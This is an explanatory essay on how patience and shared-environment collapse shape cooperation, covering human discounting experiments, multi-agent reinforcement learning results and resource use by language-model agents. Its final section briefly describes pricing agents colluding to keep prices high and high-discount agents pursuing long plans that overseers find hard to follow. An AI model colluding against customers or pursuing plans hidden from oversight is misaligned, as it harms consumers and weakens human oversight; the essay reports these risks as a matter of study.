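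The exercise summarizes the payoffs in a single number, Δr. This is the benefit of conservation on a scale where the degraded state yields 0 and intensive use yields 1. With the earlier climate numbers and γ = 0.99, the formula for long-run value gives these regimes:

| Benefit of conservation (Δr) | Regime |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Both do better by using the environment intensively |
| 0.33 to 0.50 | Tragedy |
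| 0.50 to 0.66 | Coordination |
| Above 0.66 | Comedy |

A shared environment can therefore create a social dilemma as well as resolve one. This generalizes the original result, which no longer depends on the payoffs of a public goods game. But the environment still has only two states, and it recovers with a fixed probability whatever the actors do.

*Natural tipping dynamics as catalysts of human cooperation* (*Ecological Economics*, 2026) is a later paper by the preprint's three authors and Simon Levin. The shared authors and subject suggest that it grew out of the preprint.

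Wagener and de Zeeuw (2021) examined recovery that depends on behavior and found that partial cooperation can restore a degraded system, but that this is harder than preventing the damage. A system that could physically recover may therefore never do so if the actors fail to cooperate. In the Ecological Public Good, expecting such a failure would strengthen the incentive to prevent a collapse. With m = −6 and an average recovery time of ten years, greed never disappears. If the actors expect never to cooperate enough for recovery, they treat a collapse as permanent, and greed disappears at a γ of about 0.965.

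In the model by Wang and colleagues, the risk of collective loss and the cost of cooperation rise with defection and fall with cooperation. In their main example, a group of eight needs five contributors to avoid the risk of losing everything. Universal defection, with the risk and the cost at their maximum, is always stable because one contributor cannot reach the target alone. Universal cooperation is never stable because any one of the eight can stop contributing and the group will still reach the target. Depending on the parameters, one or two stable mixtures of cooperators and defectors can also exist, and the outcome then depends on the starting point. Wang and colleagues suggest that temporary subsidies could move a population to a better outcome. Their players imitate more successful players and have no discount factor, so the model does not test the effect of patience.

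In Li and colleagues' game, each additional defector raises the risk by less than the one before, whereas in the Ecological Public Good each raises it by the same amount. If the first defector adds 20 percentage points to the chance of failure, the fifth adds only about 8. One player's choice therefore affects the risk much more when the others cooperate than when they defect. If the same curve applied to the Ecological Public Good, we should expect greed to disappear more easily and fear less easily, so that coordination problems would arise under more conditions and comedy under fewer.

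Li and colleagues also let players pay for protection that works only if enough of them pay. If one player's payment is not enough to activate the protection, making it more effective does not help the first payers start to spread among defectors.

### How people behave

People's measured discount rates are much higher than those that support cooperation in the climate example. Growiec and Prettner cite a meta-analysis of experiments that found a mean discount rate of about 33 percent a year, though with great uncertainty, and note that macroeconomic models typically use about 5 percent. For two actors with the climate numbers, greed disappears at a rate of 5 percent only if m is below about −8.5. At 33 percent, m must be below about −48, which means each degraded year must be almost ten times as bad as the full cost of cooperating.

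Growiec and Prettner also point to evidence that people discount short delays more steeply than long ones, whereas γ in the Ecological Public Good is constant. A person with such preferences might sincerely plan to cooperate from next year, but postpone it again when next year comes.

Jennifer Jacquet and colleagues tested the effect of delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013). Participants played a collective-risk game in which defecting paid immediately. The reward for cooperating came after one day, after seven weeks or, as newly planted trees, over several decades. With the longest delay, every group missed its target, while the seven-week delay had a weaker effect. This fits the claim that concern for the future matters. But the benefits of the trees might go to other people, so the longest delay tested altruism as well as patience. In the Ecological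 Public Good, γ applies only to an actor's own payoffs. The participants also faced a single target, not an environment that could collapse and recover.

A closer test could end the game at random, with the probability of another round serving as γ. Sessions would have to be very long with the climate numbers, but not with a faster collapse. For two players with the payoffs used throughout, a collapse leverage of 0.2, a recovery probability of 0.1 and m = −4, the formulas predict a tragedy if the game continues with probability 0.6, and a coordination problem if it continues with probability 0.9, or ten rounds on average. Lowering m to −8 while keeping the probability at 0.9 should produce a comedy. The experimenters would have to hide each player's choices from the other, because players who can see a defection may retaliate, and any cooperation could then come from reciprocity.

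## From learning agents in the model to AI agents in shared environments

In a coordination problem, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so comparing payoffs does not show which one the actors will reach. Barfuss and colleagues added learning to their 2020 analysis to find out. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes the method as a multi-agent version of actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error.

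### How the agents learn

An actor-critic learner has two parts. The actor is its strategy, a probability for each action in each state of the environment. The critic is a running estimate V of how much each state is worth in the long run. When the learner receives a reward r and moves from state s to state s′, it computes a reward-prediction error:

$$\delta = (1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

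If the error is positive, the step went better than expected and the learner becomes more likely to repeat the action. Single errors are noisy, because they depend on what the other agents happened to do and on whether the environment happened to collapse. The equations therefore use the average error δ̄, taken over everything that could happen under the agents' current strategies. If X(s, a) is the probability of taking action a in state s, each learning step changes it to

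$$X_{t+1}(s,a) = \frac{X_t(s,a)\,e^{\eta\bar\delta(s,a)}}{\sum_b X_t(s,b)\,e^{\eta\bar\delta(s,b)}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, and the denominator makes the probabilities sum to 1. The value of the current state is the same for both actions, so it cancels out. The odds of cooperating rise if cooperating now is worth more in the long run than defecting now, and fall if it is worth less.

In the supplement to a later article, Barfuss shows that this rule is equivalent to a form of the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how successful types spread through a population. According to the supplement, a learner would have access to the average error if it had unlimited memory of past experience, collected unlimited experience before each change of strategy, or had a perfect model of the environment and of how the others currently behave. Even with a perfect model, the learner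 would not anticipate how the others will learn.

### Which outcome they reach

Barfuss, Flack and colleagues apply these equations to the Ecological Public Good in *Collective cooperative intelligence* (2025), a PNAS perspective. They argue that researchers who study cooperation in complex systems and researchers who build learning agents need each other's methods. Their example has two agents, with m = −5, q_c = 0.2, p_r = 0.01 and the other payoffs unchanged. If both agents keep defecting, collapse takes five steps on average, and recovery takes 100.

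They ran the equations from 250 random starting strategies at each of 31 discount factors. The agents learned to defect when the discount factor γ was below about 0.7 and to cooperate when it was above about 0.85. In between, the outcome depended on their starting strategies.

The formulas for greed and fear put the boundaries of the coordination regime further apart, at 0.67 and 0.91. The learning equations explain the difference. For two agents who start out equally likely to cooperate, there is a tipping level of cooperation above which both learn to cooperate and below which both learn to defect:

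| γ | Tipping level of cooperation |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.75 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 40% |
| 0.85 | 21% |
| 0.90 | 4% |

The 61 percent at γ = 0.75 agrees with the tipping point that Barfuss locates in the supplement. At γ = 0.85, mutual defection still has a basin of attraction, but only about 4 percent of random pairs start with both agents below 21 percent cooperation, which would hardly affect the averages and quartiles in the perspective's plot. The perspective's statement that full cooperation is "globally stable" above 0.85 is slightly too strong, since a pair that starts close to full defection would stay there at any γ below 0.91.

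The size of a basin gives the probability of an outcome only if every starting strategy is equally likely, an assumption stated explicitly in the perspective. Already trained agents do not start with random strategies. In the supplement's example at γ = 0.75, if one agent starts out cooperating 95 percent of the time, its partner needs to start at only about 16.5 percent for both to learn full cooperation. A cooperative agent can therefore lead a fairly uncooperative newcomer to cooperate, but if the newcomer starts just below that level, both eventually learn to defect.

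Near the tipping point, learning is slow and can look finished when it is not. Two runs that started almost identically, one on each side of the 16.5 percent mark, seemed to settle after about 180 steps. They stayed together for more than 200 more steps, then reached opposite outcomes.

Learning also slows down when γ itself is near the transition. Barfuss and colleagues report that at a γ of about 0.75, learning takes roughly twice as long as at low discount factors and ten times as long as at high ones. Learning is faster at high discount factors partly because these runs leave out the factor (1 − γ), so patient agents add up larger totals and change their strategies more at each step.

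The perspective also shows the hysteresis described earlier. As γ rose slowly during learning, the agents switched from defection to cooperation at about 0.83, and as it fell, they kept cooperating until about 0.7. This loop is narrower than the range from 0.67 to 0.91 because Barfuss used a different type of learner that never stops exploring. Even after learning to defect, these agents occasionally cooperate, which makes cooperation slightly more attractive to the other agent, so defection breaks down at a lower γ. The earlier type of learner would not have worked because its equation can barely raise an action's probability once it gets close enough to zero.

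### When learners have limited experience

Most learning algorithms adjust after every step, using only their own experience. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, show how much this can matter. They studied Q-learning, in which an agent keeps an estimate of each action's value and updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. Two such agents played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, with no environment that could collapse. Mutual cooperation gave each agent a reward of 3, mutual defection gave each a reward of 1, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got 0.

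Averaged equations of the kind described above predict that these agents settle within a few hundred steps, each cooperating about 23 percent of the time. When Goll and colleagues ran the algorithm with γ = 0.8, one pair that started out mostly cooperative appeared to have learned mutual cooperation and kept it up for about two million steps. Cooperation then broke down and ended up rising and falling in a permanent cycle. The averaged equations describe learners that collect a large batch of experience before each update, and they match the algorithm well only for batches of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 steps.

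The cycle occurs because an agent rarely updates its estimate of an action it rarely takes. While both agents cooperate almost all the time, their estimates of defection stay out of date and can take millions of steps to catch up. When one agent finally changes its behavior, the other's estimates become outdated, and the process repeats.

With this experiment's main settings, the cycles appear when γ exceeds about 0.75. The discount factor does not affect the incentives in this game, because the agents face the same possible payoffs at every step, whatever they did before, so its whole effect comes from the learning algorithm. In the Ecological Public Good, a higher γ makes cooperation more worthwhile, but for learners like these it could also make behavior less stable. Goll and colleagues expect similar behavior in environments with two states and rare transitions between them, which roughly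 describes the climate version of the model. A simulation in which patient agents cooperate for a long time is therefore weak evidence that cooperation is stable. Goll and colleagues recommend checking whether the agents' value estimates are still drifting.

Noise can also help agents learn to cooperate. The 2025 perspective cites a comparison of the deterministic equations with noisy simulations, in which the noise was highly beneficial. The effect of limited experience seems to depend on the algorithm and the game, so a real learner may not closely follow the thresholds of 0.67 and 0.91, which mark where the incentives change.

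Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, found another problem for learners in larger groups. They placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid, gave them a γ of 0.9, and let each one see how many of its neighbors had cooperated. Cooperation was highest with three neighbors. With one neighbor, agents cooperated almost only through random exploration, and with twelve, an agent typically cooperated for one round and then defected again. More neighbors mean more situations to learn about, and the agents with twelve never formed a stable policy. The experiment does not test the 2020 model, because its agents can react to what others did and do not share an environment. But it suggests that large groups can be hard for learners even apart from the weaker incentives described earlier.

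### A "generalizable insight" for cooperative AI

Barfuss moved from climate policy to AI in a seminar on 19 May 2022, which the Cooperative AI Foundation announced on its *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022) page as a proposal for a research agenda. In the slides, *Collective Cooperative Intelligence*, Barfuss (2022) presented the result for two agents and wrote that it "provides generalizable insight for cooperative AI". The agenda had three stages: an efficient mathematical description of learning agents, general principles of cooperation, and the use of those principles in AI systems. The 2020 result belongs to the second stage.

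Barfuss's later statements are more cautious about the third. The 2025 perspective describes tipping points and hysteresis as highly likely in large learning systems too, but the conditions for them as an open question. In a workshop talk in May 2025, Barfuss mentioned agents based on large language models (LLMs) only as a frontier and described the aim of the work as "modeling for understanding - not scaling for engineering".

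There are good reasons to apply the result to AI agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their developers choose the discount factor, γ, before training begins, whereas nobody can set a government's. The equations also describe such agents more literally than they describe states or cities.

As with governments, though, the meaning of γ depends on the length of a time step. An agent that acts once a second with a γ of 0.99 gives a reward ten minutes away a weight of about 0.002. If overuse would exhaust a shared resource in a week, this agent gives almost no weight to that loss, even though a γ of 0.99 per year would make a government unusually patient.

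A developer who controls all the agents can also take the simpler route of including the others' rewards in each agent's reward. Barfuss and colleagues note that this clearly increases cooperation. Suppose the public goods game described at the start is played without any environment, and each agent receives the average of the two payoffs. Against a cooperator, an agent then gets 1 by cooperating and 0.5 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets 0.5 and 0, so cooperation is better in both cases, even at γ = 0. The 2020 result is more useful when different owners train agents to serve their own interests, because nobody can then make every agent's reward include the others' rewards.

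But having many owners also means having many agents, each with little influence over the shared environment. With the perspective's parameters and ten agents, greed disappears only above a γ of about 0.98, compared with 0.67 for two agents. Fear remains at every γ with ten agents, so even very patient agents would face a coordination problem.

The model also makes cooperation easy to find, because its agents have one action that counts as cooperating and know which of two states they are in. In most research on learning agents, as the perspective explains, agents have to discover a long sequence of actions to cooperate. Such an agent could care a great deal about the future and never find the behavior that would protect it.

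### Language-model agents

A deployed LLM agent usually does not learn by the equations above. Its developer may have used a discount factor in training, but no setting in the finished agent fixes how much later rewards count. How much the agent considers the future depends on its training, its instructions and the information available to it.

The idea that artificial agents could create their own commons problems is older than language models. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) traces it to Turner, who argued in 1993 that distributed artificial agents sharing a limited resource can reproduce the structure of a commons. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organizations, describes how agents that each rationally pursue their owners' goals together degrade a resource they all need. It argues that LLM agents are particularly prone to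 this because they may overlook the need to preserve a resource unless someone states it explicitly. Even an agent told to preserve the resource may weigh immediate use against later use differently than its owner intended.

For these agents, "caring for the future" would therefore have to come partly from their instructions. But an owner who writes those instructions faces the same dilemma as the actors in the model. According to the framework, counterparties that do not restrain themselves quickly extract more from a shared resource than agents that respect it, a risk that corresponds to "fear" in the model.

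One of the framework's examples is a team of agents that share a fixed pool of API credits, which pay for calls to an outside software service and reset every day. In the Ecological Public Good, patience is much less effective when recovery is this quick. Suppose that each agent decides every hour whether to hold back, that the pool has a 10 percent chance of running out each hour if all the agents overuse it, and that an empty pool resets after 12 hours on average. Suppose also that holding back has the same costs and benefits as cooperation in the earlier examples.

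For two agents with γ close to 1, greed disappears if an hour without credits has a payoff below about −1.9. For ten agents, the payoff has to be below about −32.5, more than six times as bad as the full cost of holding back. The daily reset limits the damage but also gives agents less reason to prevent it.

*Draining the Energy Commons* studies groups of LLM agents that overuse a shared energy supply. Its design draws on a classic fisheries model in which the resource regrows fastest at half its maximum level, so users can take the most in the long run by keeping it there. The Ecological Public Good has no such gradual regrowth.

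The study treats the overuse as a self-defeating failure of coordination, whereas the tragedy of the commons is usually explained by each user acting rationally. If this holds for LLM agents in general, the 2020 result applies to them less directly, because a higher γ works by changing which action is in an agent's interest. An agent that harms itself by overusing a resource already has an incentive to stop, and may instead need better information or a way to coordinate with the others.

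LLM agents could also play the randomly ending game proposed earlier for human players. With two agents and the perspective's parameters, the formulas predict a tragedy if the chance of another round is 0.6, a coordination problem if it is 0.8 and a comedy if it is 0.95. The experimenters would have to disguise the game, because a language model's training data probably includes many texts about the prisoner's dilemma, and the model might repeat them.

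### When patience does harm

The model includes only the actors' own payoffs, so cooperation in the model can be bad for everyone else. If two pricing agents work for rival sellers, "cooperating" means keeping prices high, and customers pay more. Goll and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Bertrand and colleagues that Q-learners can collude in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Patience can help sustain such collusion, as it does other cooperation based on reciprocity.

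The mechanism in the 2020 paper could have the same effect without retaliation against a particular seller. If undercutting a competitor risks a long price war, the price war is the degraded state for the sellers. Agents that care enough about future profits would avoid it by keeping prices high.

A high γ also applies to rewards that have nothing to do with the shared resource. It gives an agent more reason to accept less reward now for an advantage much later, and the people overseeing the agent may find such long plans harder to follow. A developer could therefore reasonably prefer agents with a short horizon and protect the resource by other means. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points to monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which classical research on the commons found can sustain a shared resource. A hard limit on each agent's use of the credit pool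 would work at any discount factor.
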